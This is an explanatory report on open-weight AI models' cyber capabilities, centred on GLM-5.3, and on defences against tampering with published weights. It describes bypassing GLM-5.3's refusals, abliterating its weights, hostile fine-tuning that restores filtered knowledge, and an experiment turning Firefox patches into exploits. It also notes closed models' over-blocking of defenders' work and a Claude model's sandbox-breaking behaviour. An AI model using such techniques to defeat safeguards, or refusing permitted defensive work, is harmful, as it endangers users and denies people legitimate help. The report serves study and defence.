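Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the length of that lag is a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, implies a lag of about four months.

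Estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, differ more. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put it around four months behind leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, using an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from several tests.

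Whether the lag is four months or six to seven matters because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. A four-month lag in August would make GLM-5.3 roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would match it to the models of January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic knew of Mythos Preview. A model may also be close to the best closed models at one part of an attack and well behind at another, which a single number for the lag doesn't reflect.

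### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary measure with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

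On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Twelve days later Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, but that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". They judged that this significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

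One of the two lines of evidence supporting the criticism concerned ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) report the scores from Anthropic's tests. Irregular, the security firm whose test environments had let several models reach real companies, published its own results in October.

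| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for flaws in part of Google Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program, in Anthropic's own benchmark | 4 per cent of tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 per cent |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

The differences in the first two tests are small enough to be due to chance. In the second, GLM-5.3 also surpassed Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model that scored zero, and that comparison matters most for marginal risk. GLM-5.3 was much further behind in Irregular's scenarios, which required the model to move through several machines in turn, while Anthropic's tests focused on breaking a single program.

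Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also abliterated the model, which means editing its weights to suppress refusals, and it then refused 6 per cent of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware. Irregular saw no refusals in its offensive tests.

Tom's Hardware was sceptical of the report's significance. It said that altered open-weight models were already common, and that running a model as large as GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power. It also noted that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares. That commercial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's measurements, but CAISI's assessment is consistent with them. The cost of hardware is a weaker objection, because people can pay a hosting company to run the model.

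A more serious doubt is whether GLM-5.3 finds flaws or recalls them. Irregular examined successful runs in which the model had looked for vulnerabilities in public code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in roughly 80 per cent of these runs, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that recognises an old version of a program may score well without being able to find new flaws. But memory cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's results, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device drivers.

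### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

The most realistic public test used current software. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. Anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this within that interval, which programmers call the patch gap.

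The model had only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read a file on the visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic offline environment, so a beginner could not have got the same result for $1,000. They spent about as much on attacking Google Chrome and failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

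Ament and colleagues told the model that the task was a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, intervened. However, companies that host a model can still monitor and ban their customers.

The experiment is strong evidence of ability, but it does not show whether anyone has attempted such an attack or caused harm with one. An attacker would still have to bring victims to the page and profit from what it stole. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

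### Whether the feared disaster came

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that there was little public evidence that much had changed in the month or more since the release of GLM-5.3's weights, even though the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected that such a release would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new order of risk.

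Lambert was judging his opponents by their own predictions. He later quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic's warning that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. A collapse of major services would be hard to hide, so its absence counts against the most dramatic forecasts. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of more theft and espionage, which victims may take months to discover. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and investigators can rarely identify a model that ran on an attacker's own machine.

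Events soon cast some doubt on the argument. In October, researchers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code. Some people called the month "Black October". On 29 October, there were reports that hackers might have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance.

Lambert (2026) returned to the question the next day in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and that some AI safety writers deserved more credit for describing the danger soberly. He saw the strain on security teams as a sign that people were finding and repairing flaws. He also thought the Firefox experiment showed how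 many things must go right for an attacker before anyone is harmed.

He does not attribute any of October's incidents to an open-weight model, and he points out that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that somebody has found and reported, often before an attacker has used it. Closed models find such flaws too, and selected defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 by the time of Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3. Many of October's disclosures came within two months of GLM-5.3's release, but that timing is no evidence that the model caused them. To link the model to an attack, investigators would need evidence such as the attacker's server or a hosting company's records, and they would then have to ask whether the attacker could have done the same with another model.

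### What openness contributes

Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, after closed models blocked its investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, but they were an advantage for a victim investigating a break-in.

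Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that systems that can stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, called this overstated. One successful investigation is weak evidence for a claim about millions of attacks. A developer of closed models could also remove some of the difficulty by approving defenders in advance, though a company that learns of a break-in has little time to apply.

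Broader evidence also suggests that open models are useful for defence. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, cites the security firm Aisle, which reproduced many of the publicised Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper open-weight models. It also cites work by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, in which a group of cooperating open models found ten unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome. Attackers could use the same method. But if modest open models could already do this, a stronger one adds less new danger than a comparison with no AI would suggest.

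Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on the software. Delangue argues that it favours defenders of open-source programs, which many people can inspect and repair, and attackers of proprietary ones, whose makers relied partly on keeping the code secret. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that AI has so far helped defenders more. He does not assume that this will last, because he expects governments to train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons.

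Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from models they could download. The experiments on abliteration required access to the weights, as did those that measured how much dangerous ability a model's refusals hide. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, said that open models increase transparency and help people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open models make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely", according to CBS News. Publishing a model's weights makes its faults easier to study but doesn't make it easier for the developer to correct them.

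Even if open models never stop an attack, they give their users privacy and independence. Privacy matters to a hospital or law firm with confidential records. Independence means that a government can keep using a downloaded model if a foreign company or its government decides to cut off access, which is why the column in The Indian Express considers dependence on Mythos an unacceptable risk for India's critical infrastructure. Independence also limits the power of the few companies that can build leading models. The formula for added harm includes these benefits only where an open model prevents an attack, so a release could increase harm and still be worthwhile.

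## Building models that resist tampering

A developer that wants the benefits of publishing weights can try to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". An attacker needs computing power, data, skill and time, so a defence that only multiplies the computing power required may change nothing if that amount was tiny to begin with.

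Trained refusals are a weak barrier because the model's weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer. This section covers how developers can keep a model from learning that knowledge in the first place, or train the finished model so that the ability to answer is harder to restore through retraining.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with little knowledge of biological weapons but the usual knowledge of everything else. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including WMDP-Bio (a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses) and a collection of 24,453 scientific documents on the same subjects.

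They first had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest were flagged, and a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated whether each one concerned biological threats or only shared some vocabulary with the subject. They removed documents that scored above a set threshold. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it needed 0.83 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

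O'Brien and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker filter. In the main phase of training, both filters removed every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the total, without using the classifier. In a shorter final phase, the stronger filter again removed everything flagged (9.4 per cent), while the weaker one used the classifier to keep some flagged documents and removed 5.0 per cent. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and an unfiltered model on the same amount of text for comparison.

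The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Measuring the effect of filtering on dangerous knowledge was harder, because always picking the longest answer in WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others, on which the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with *circuit breaking*, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text.

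Filtering withstood tampering much better than circuit breaking did. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the collection of biology documents for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much hostile training as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

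### What it costs to undo

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model takes about ten hours on a single data-centre processor and costs less than $100. The filtering took about 2,900 processor-hours (80 similar processors for a day and a half).

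Data may cost an attacker more than computing. The documents and questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material might need expert help to assemble it. But that expense falls on whoever compiles a collection first. Researchers can already apply for the WMDP documents, and a leaked or published collection would make the next attack cheaper.

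In some fields the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins and close relatives from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

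The same repair cost around $15 for a model with 650 million weights, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost about $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist but not a government, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step to filtering, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, which lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), they took one step that raised the loss on a selection of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

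In their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, filtering alone withstood 0.10 million tokens of further training and the combined method withstood 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model. But even 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the larger model, so the barrier was still low.

| Defence | Size of model | Ability that researchers tried to restore | Hostile training |
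|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering text on biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | Answering questions | Still resistant at up to 305 million tokens |
| Filtering viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | Restored for less than $80 |
| Filtering medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Predicting medical text | Restored after 0.10 million tokens |
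| Filtering and suppressing medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Predicting medical text | Restored after 2.09 million tokens |

These results cannot be used to rank the filters, because each team measured something different. A model may, for example, pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer medical questions. A claim that a defence withstands a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it also specifies which ability was measured and the level of recovery.

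### Where filtering falls short

Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. The details of a filter may matter a lot, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it. Outsiders therefore can't tell why one filter succeeded and another failed.

A model can also use information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's summary. A user with a search tool could supply documents in the same way, although someone who can find the right document may not need the model. It is less clear how well a filtered model would find and combine many sources in a long project. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, but Casper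 and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when it was given the summary. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined hostile fine-tuning with supplied documents. Weakness to supplied documents can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could keep sensitive documents in a separate library and open it only to trusted users.

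Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for changing general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues review experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs no specific facts to be rude or compliant, while knowledge of a laboratory method comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

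Cybersecurity is harder still, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. A model that had never read about memory errors would be worse at writing secure software. Hacking skill may also grow out of general programming ability, which no developer would want to remove. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

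Filtering out medical knowledge also damaged knowledge of biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions. More precise filters may reduce this side effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and got the same reduction in the unwanted ability with less damage to others. Other researchers confine sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training and delete those weights before release. The developer can then keep a complete version for trusted users.

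### Training against simulated attacks

Filtering has to happen before or during the most expensive stage of training. A developer with a finished model can instead try *unlearning*, further training meant to remove knowledge. One common method pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other text steady. Glarou and Jaggi applied this method to their largest filtered model, and the amount of hostile training needed rose only from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens.

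*Tamper-resistant training* simulates attacks on a model during training to prepare it for later ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a leading example, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues developed. TAR has two nested loops.

The inner loop plays the attacker. It starts from the current weights, fine-tunes them for several steps on harmful answers, and measures how far the altered model now prefers such answers to refusals. The outer loop plays the defender. It goes back to the weights as they were before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would have done less damage. The process then repeats with another simulated attack. In simplified notation, the training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

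E[T(a(θ))] + λ × R(θ)

- *θ* is the model's weights before an attack.
- *a* is a simulated attack, drawn from a set that the developer chose, and *a*(*θ*) is the weights after it.
- *T* is the tampering loss, which is high if the attacked model prefers harmful answers and low if it still prefers to refuse.
- E means the average over the simulated attacks.
- *R* is the retain loss, which measures damage to ordinary use. It rises when the unattacked model predicts harmless text badly or when its internal activity on that text drifts from the original.
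- *λ* (lambda) sets how much weight to give ordinary use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a change to the weights would lower the average tampering loss from 3.0 to 1.0 but raise the retain loss from 0.2 to 0.9. If *λ* is 1, the sum falls from 3.2 to 1.9, so training pushes the weights towards the change. If *λ* is 4, the sum rises from 3.8 to 4.6, so training pushes them away from it. When setting *λ*, the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for resistance to tampering.

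Another method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that each step of training towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker who persisted would end up with a compliant but less useful model.

Defences against tampering have performed poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues report that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps and many failed within dozens. Defences that survived longer usually seriously damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

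One likely reason for the gap is that a defence trained on one set of simulated attacks may fail against different data or settings, and a real attacker can try many. Kuo and colleagues found that defences built against fine-tuning can also fail against other kinds of edit. The knowledge may also remain in the model, since later training often hides an ability without removing it.

### When a defence changes an attacker's choice

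A defence can work exactly as designed and still not reduce harm, because the attacker may have another way to get the same ability. Let *V* be what the restored ability is worth to an attacker and *C* the cost of restoring it. Let *V*′ and *C*′ be the value and cost of the best alternative, such as another open-weight model. The attacker prefers to restore the protected model when

V − C > V′ − C′

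In an invented example, a criminal gang expects to make $20,000 by restoring an ability in a new model, or $8,000 by using an older model that costs $1,000 to set up. The older model would leave it with $7,000. If the new model has no defence and restoring the ability costs $100, the gang keeps $19,900. A defence that makes restoration 20 times as expensive raises the cost to $2,000, but the gang still keeps $18,000, so it still chooses the new model. It switches to the older model only if restoration costs more than $13,000.

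If the older model is just as good for the gang's purposes, it also brings in $20,000, and the gang switches to it as soon as restoration costs more than $1,000. The crime then no longer involves the developer's model, but the gang still keeps $19,000, only $900 less than before. To stop the gang altogether, each route would have to cost more than the $20,000 it brings in. A defence can prevent the most harm when a model is well ahead of the alternatives, which is also when the defence has to be strongest.

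The example leaves out sharing. Once one group restores an ability and uploads the modified model, *C* falls to almost nothing for everyone else. The developer should therefore estimate *C* for the most capable attacker, who could be a skilled enthusiast with no criminal purpose. Defences that depend on scarce data have a similar weakness, because one published dataset could help attackers restore many models.

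### Testing under hostile fine-tuning

A model's refusals can hide much of what an altered copy could do, so a developer needs to test, before release, what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise says that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Such testing also shows whether a tamper-resistant defence works under conditions its designers did not anticipate.

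Wallace and colleagues ran such tests on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They used OpenAI's own advanced training software, so they were better equipped than most attackers would be. They tried both to remove the model's refusals and to make it more capable, since an attacker would have reason to do both. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

A hostile test that fails to produce a dangerous model gives only limited reassurance. It sets a lower bound on what the model could do, because another attacker may have better data, choose better settings or combine several kinds of attack. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' combination of filtering and circuit breaking held when they supplied documents alone but failed when they added hostile fine-tuning. Attack methods also improve after a model is released, when the developer can no longer change the copies.

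Results would be more useful if developers reported how much ability a model regained at each level of effort, including the cost of data and labour. A statement that a model "resisted fine-tuning" could refer to ten steps or ten thousand. Researchers do not yet agree on a standard set of attacks, or on whether to count steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, so different developers' tests are difficult to compare.

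Casper and colleagues looked at ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the developers mentioned filtering or curating data for safety. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported tests under tampering. Some developers may have done such work without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers rated curating the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights among the most important measures for open-weight models.

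### Tracing models after release

*Model provenance* methods are meant to identify which model a copy came from and what has been done to it since. They could help a hosting site recognise a banned model uploaded under a new name, or help a developer enforce its licence, but they don't prevent tampering. They could also find some of the altered models that are missed by counts based on names and descriptions because their makers don't disclose the original model.

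A developer can prepare for this by adding a *watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies the model. Some watermarks are slight patterns in the text a model writes, but these often depend on the software that picks each word, which the user can replace. More durable watermarks are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a particular prompt. They can still disappear when someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it, merges it with another or trains a new model on its answers.

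Other methods need no preparation. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so statistical tests can compare two models and estimate whether one descends from the other or they were trained separately. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but comparing every pair among 10,000 models would take about 50 million comparisons, and Hugging Face hosts far more models than that. Models merged from several parents are also harder to trace, as are distilled models, which may have a different internal structure from the model they copy.

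A developer could also use cryptography to prove that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular set of documents. A company building on the model could then check a safety claim without seeing the training data. But for models with billions of weights, producing such a proof takes far too much computing to be practical.

The UK AI Security Institute compares provenance methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. Investigators also need access to the model, such as a copy on a public website or a seized server, though some methods need only its answers. They therefore cannot trace a copy that someone runs in private and never shares.

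## Release decisions, access terms and checks on use

No current method reliably stops people from restoring dangerous abilities to published weights, so a developer's best chance to limit misuse comes before release, when it decides who gets the model and on what terms.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer has several options between keeping a model to itself and publishing the weights. It can admit a few testers, sell hosted access, or let only approved organisations download the weights. In a *staged release*, the developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Before releasing the last version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

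Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, first to security partners it had vetted, who tested the model, and then more widely through an API. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such a delay gives testers time to find dangerous abilities and software makers time to repair flaws that the model has exposed. But it did not make GLM-5.3's refusals durable, since Anthropic's researchers later got round most of them with simple techniques.

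Little misuse during an early stage of release is also weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. Testers who know that the developer is watching may behave well, and people who plan to misuse a model may wait until the weights are released.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026 is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise specialising in AI safety. It adapts an earlier framework that assumed the developer could monitor and withdraw a model after release. The new framework applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the best models in dangerous fields.

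The earlier framework defined *red lines*, which are unacceptable outcomes, and *yellow lines*, which are early warnings of them. To judge how close a release would come to these lines, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* covers where people will use the model and who can oversee them.
- *Threat source* covers who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like the developer's own.
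- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without safeguards, including abilities that a well-resourced group could add by fine-tuning.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The framework gives no numbers or formula for this, so developers have to make an overall judgement, and two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

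The threshold is lower for open weights because the same ability is more dangerous when anyone can download the model. If a hosted model and an open-weight model are equally good at finding software flaws, only the hosted model's developer can filter requests and ban attackers. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one.

Publishing a model also gives defenders access to it, which can raise resilience. Tse and colleagues accept that thresholds might rise over time for this reason, but only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers.

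The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because even altered versions would pose a broadly acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot reverse the release, and others have to limit the harm.

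The framework is not binding. Z.ai does not promise in it to apply the zones to its own models or to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a line, and ignoring the recommendations carries no penalty. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release but does not say which zone it belonged to. Z.ai helped to write that account, so it is not independent evidence that the release was safe. Critics can, however, use the framework as a published standard for judging Z.ai's next release.

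Toh and Jain propose a stricter system with three levels of access. Weak models for education could have open weights, but developers would not publish the weights of the most capable ones. A model's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record would each indicate a level, and the strictest of these levels would apply. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the levels, because developers would otherwise be judging themselves.

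Both proposals depend on other developers taking part. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer may then only delay the spread of an ability until a competitor publishes a model that has it.

### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, offering it through Project Glasswing from April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

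In June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Such requirements matter because outsiders had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor on the day Anthropic announced it.

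Partners could do work that Anthropic blocks for ordinary customers. A third-party digest of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, reports that classifiers monitored partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. A partner could therefore write an exploit to test its own software, but Anthropic might discover abuse only after the model had answered.

Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is available to the public, and Mythos to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Fable's classifiers block requests to write exploits or test networks by simulated attack, along with most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that another Claude model answers the blocked requests. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes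 for cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for American government work.

OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its models for the most sensitive security work. In September 2026 it said its Daybreak programme would widen access to GPT-6 Astra and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards.

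### What the developer records, and how access ends

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required everything users sent and received to be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that this requirement overrode earlier agreements to keep no data, and that Anthropic logged any staff access to the data and did not train models on it. Anthropic could keep an exchange for up to two years if a classifier flagged it as a possible breach of the rules, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

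Anthropic stores request data because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. Companies with confidential data objected, and Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for its 5.1 models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30-day retention as the default and offers business customers an alternative with automated monitoring. Automated monitoring protects privacy, but it can flag only patterns it recognises. If Anthropic later learns of a new kind of abuse, it cannot search for it in requests it did not keep.

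Because Anthropic hosts these models, it can end a customer's access by closing the account. Customers can also lose access without any breach. On 12 June, less than a week after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models because the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to them. A defender that depended on Mythos 5 would have lost the use of it.

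### The cost to defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing included roughly 200 organisations after its expansion, which would be about 0.1 per cent of those who need the tools even if they numbered only 200,000.

Organisations that are not partners can still benefit when a partner repairs a widely used program, by installing the update. But a small town's payment system may run on software that no partner examines. Organisations that install updates slowly can even become more exposed, because an attacker can study a published repair to find the original flaw.

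Price was another barrier. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a code review that used 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would have cost $7,500. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the participants it admitted and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups it chose. The same review costs $2,400 at Mythos 5.2's starting prices of $8 and $40.

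Anthropic also gives business customers outside the cybersecurity programme narrower access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them. A customer can therefore get help with its own software but can't ask the model for anything else. This arrangement is less secure if a customer can submit somebody else's code, as an attacker would want to.

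Safeguards on the public models can also block work that poses little danger. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 produced about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that the new safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right, many of the earlier blocks stopped such work.

Such blocks matter most during an attack, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. Defenders may also now have less time to respond. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig had just documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack.

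Restricted access gives the chosen defenders a head start, which lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, and in Anthropic's tests that model was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Both attackers and organisations outside Glasswing could then use a similar model.

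### What a licence can achieve

Developers who publish weights can still set conditions in a licence. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission to use the models. The few companies of that size have lawyers, well-known products and money to lose, so Meta has a reasonable chance of discovering a breach and making it costly. Even a much smaller firm may obey a licence because its customers or investors ask whether it has the right to use the model.

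A developer may be unable to enforce its terms even against a user it can identify. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but in 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. Meta called such use unauthorised, but it had no account to close, and a lawsuit was unlikely to affect the Chinese army. Özcan and colleagues treat the case as an allegation and cite it to argue that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms attached to them.

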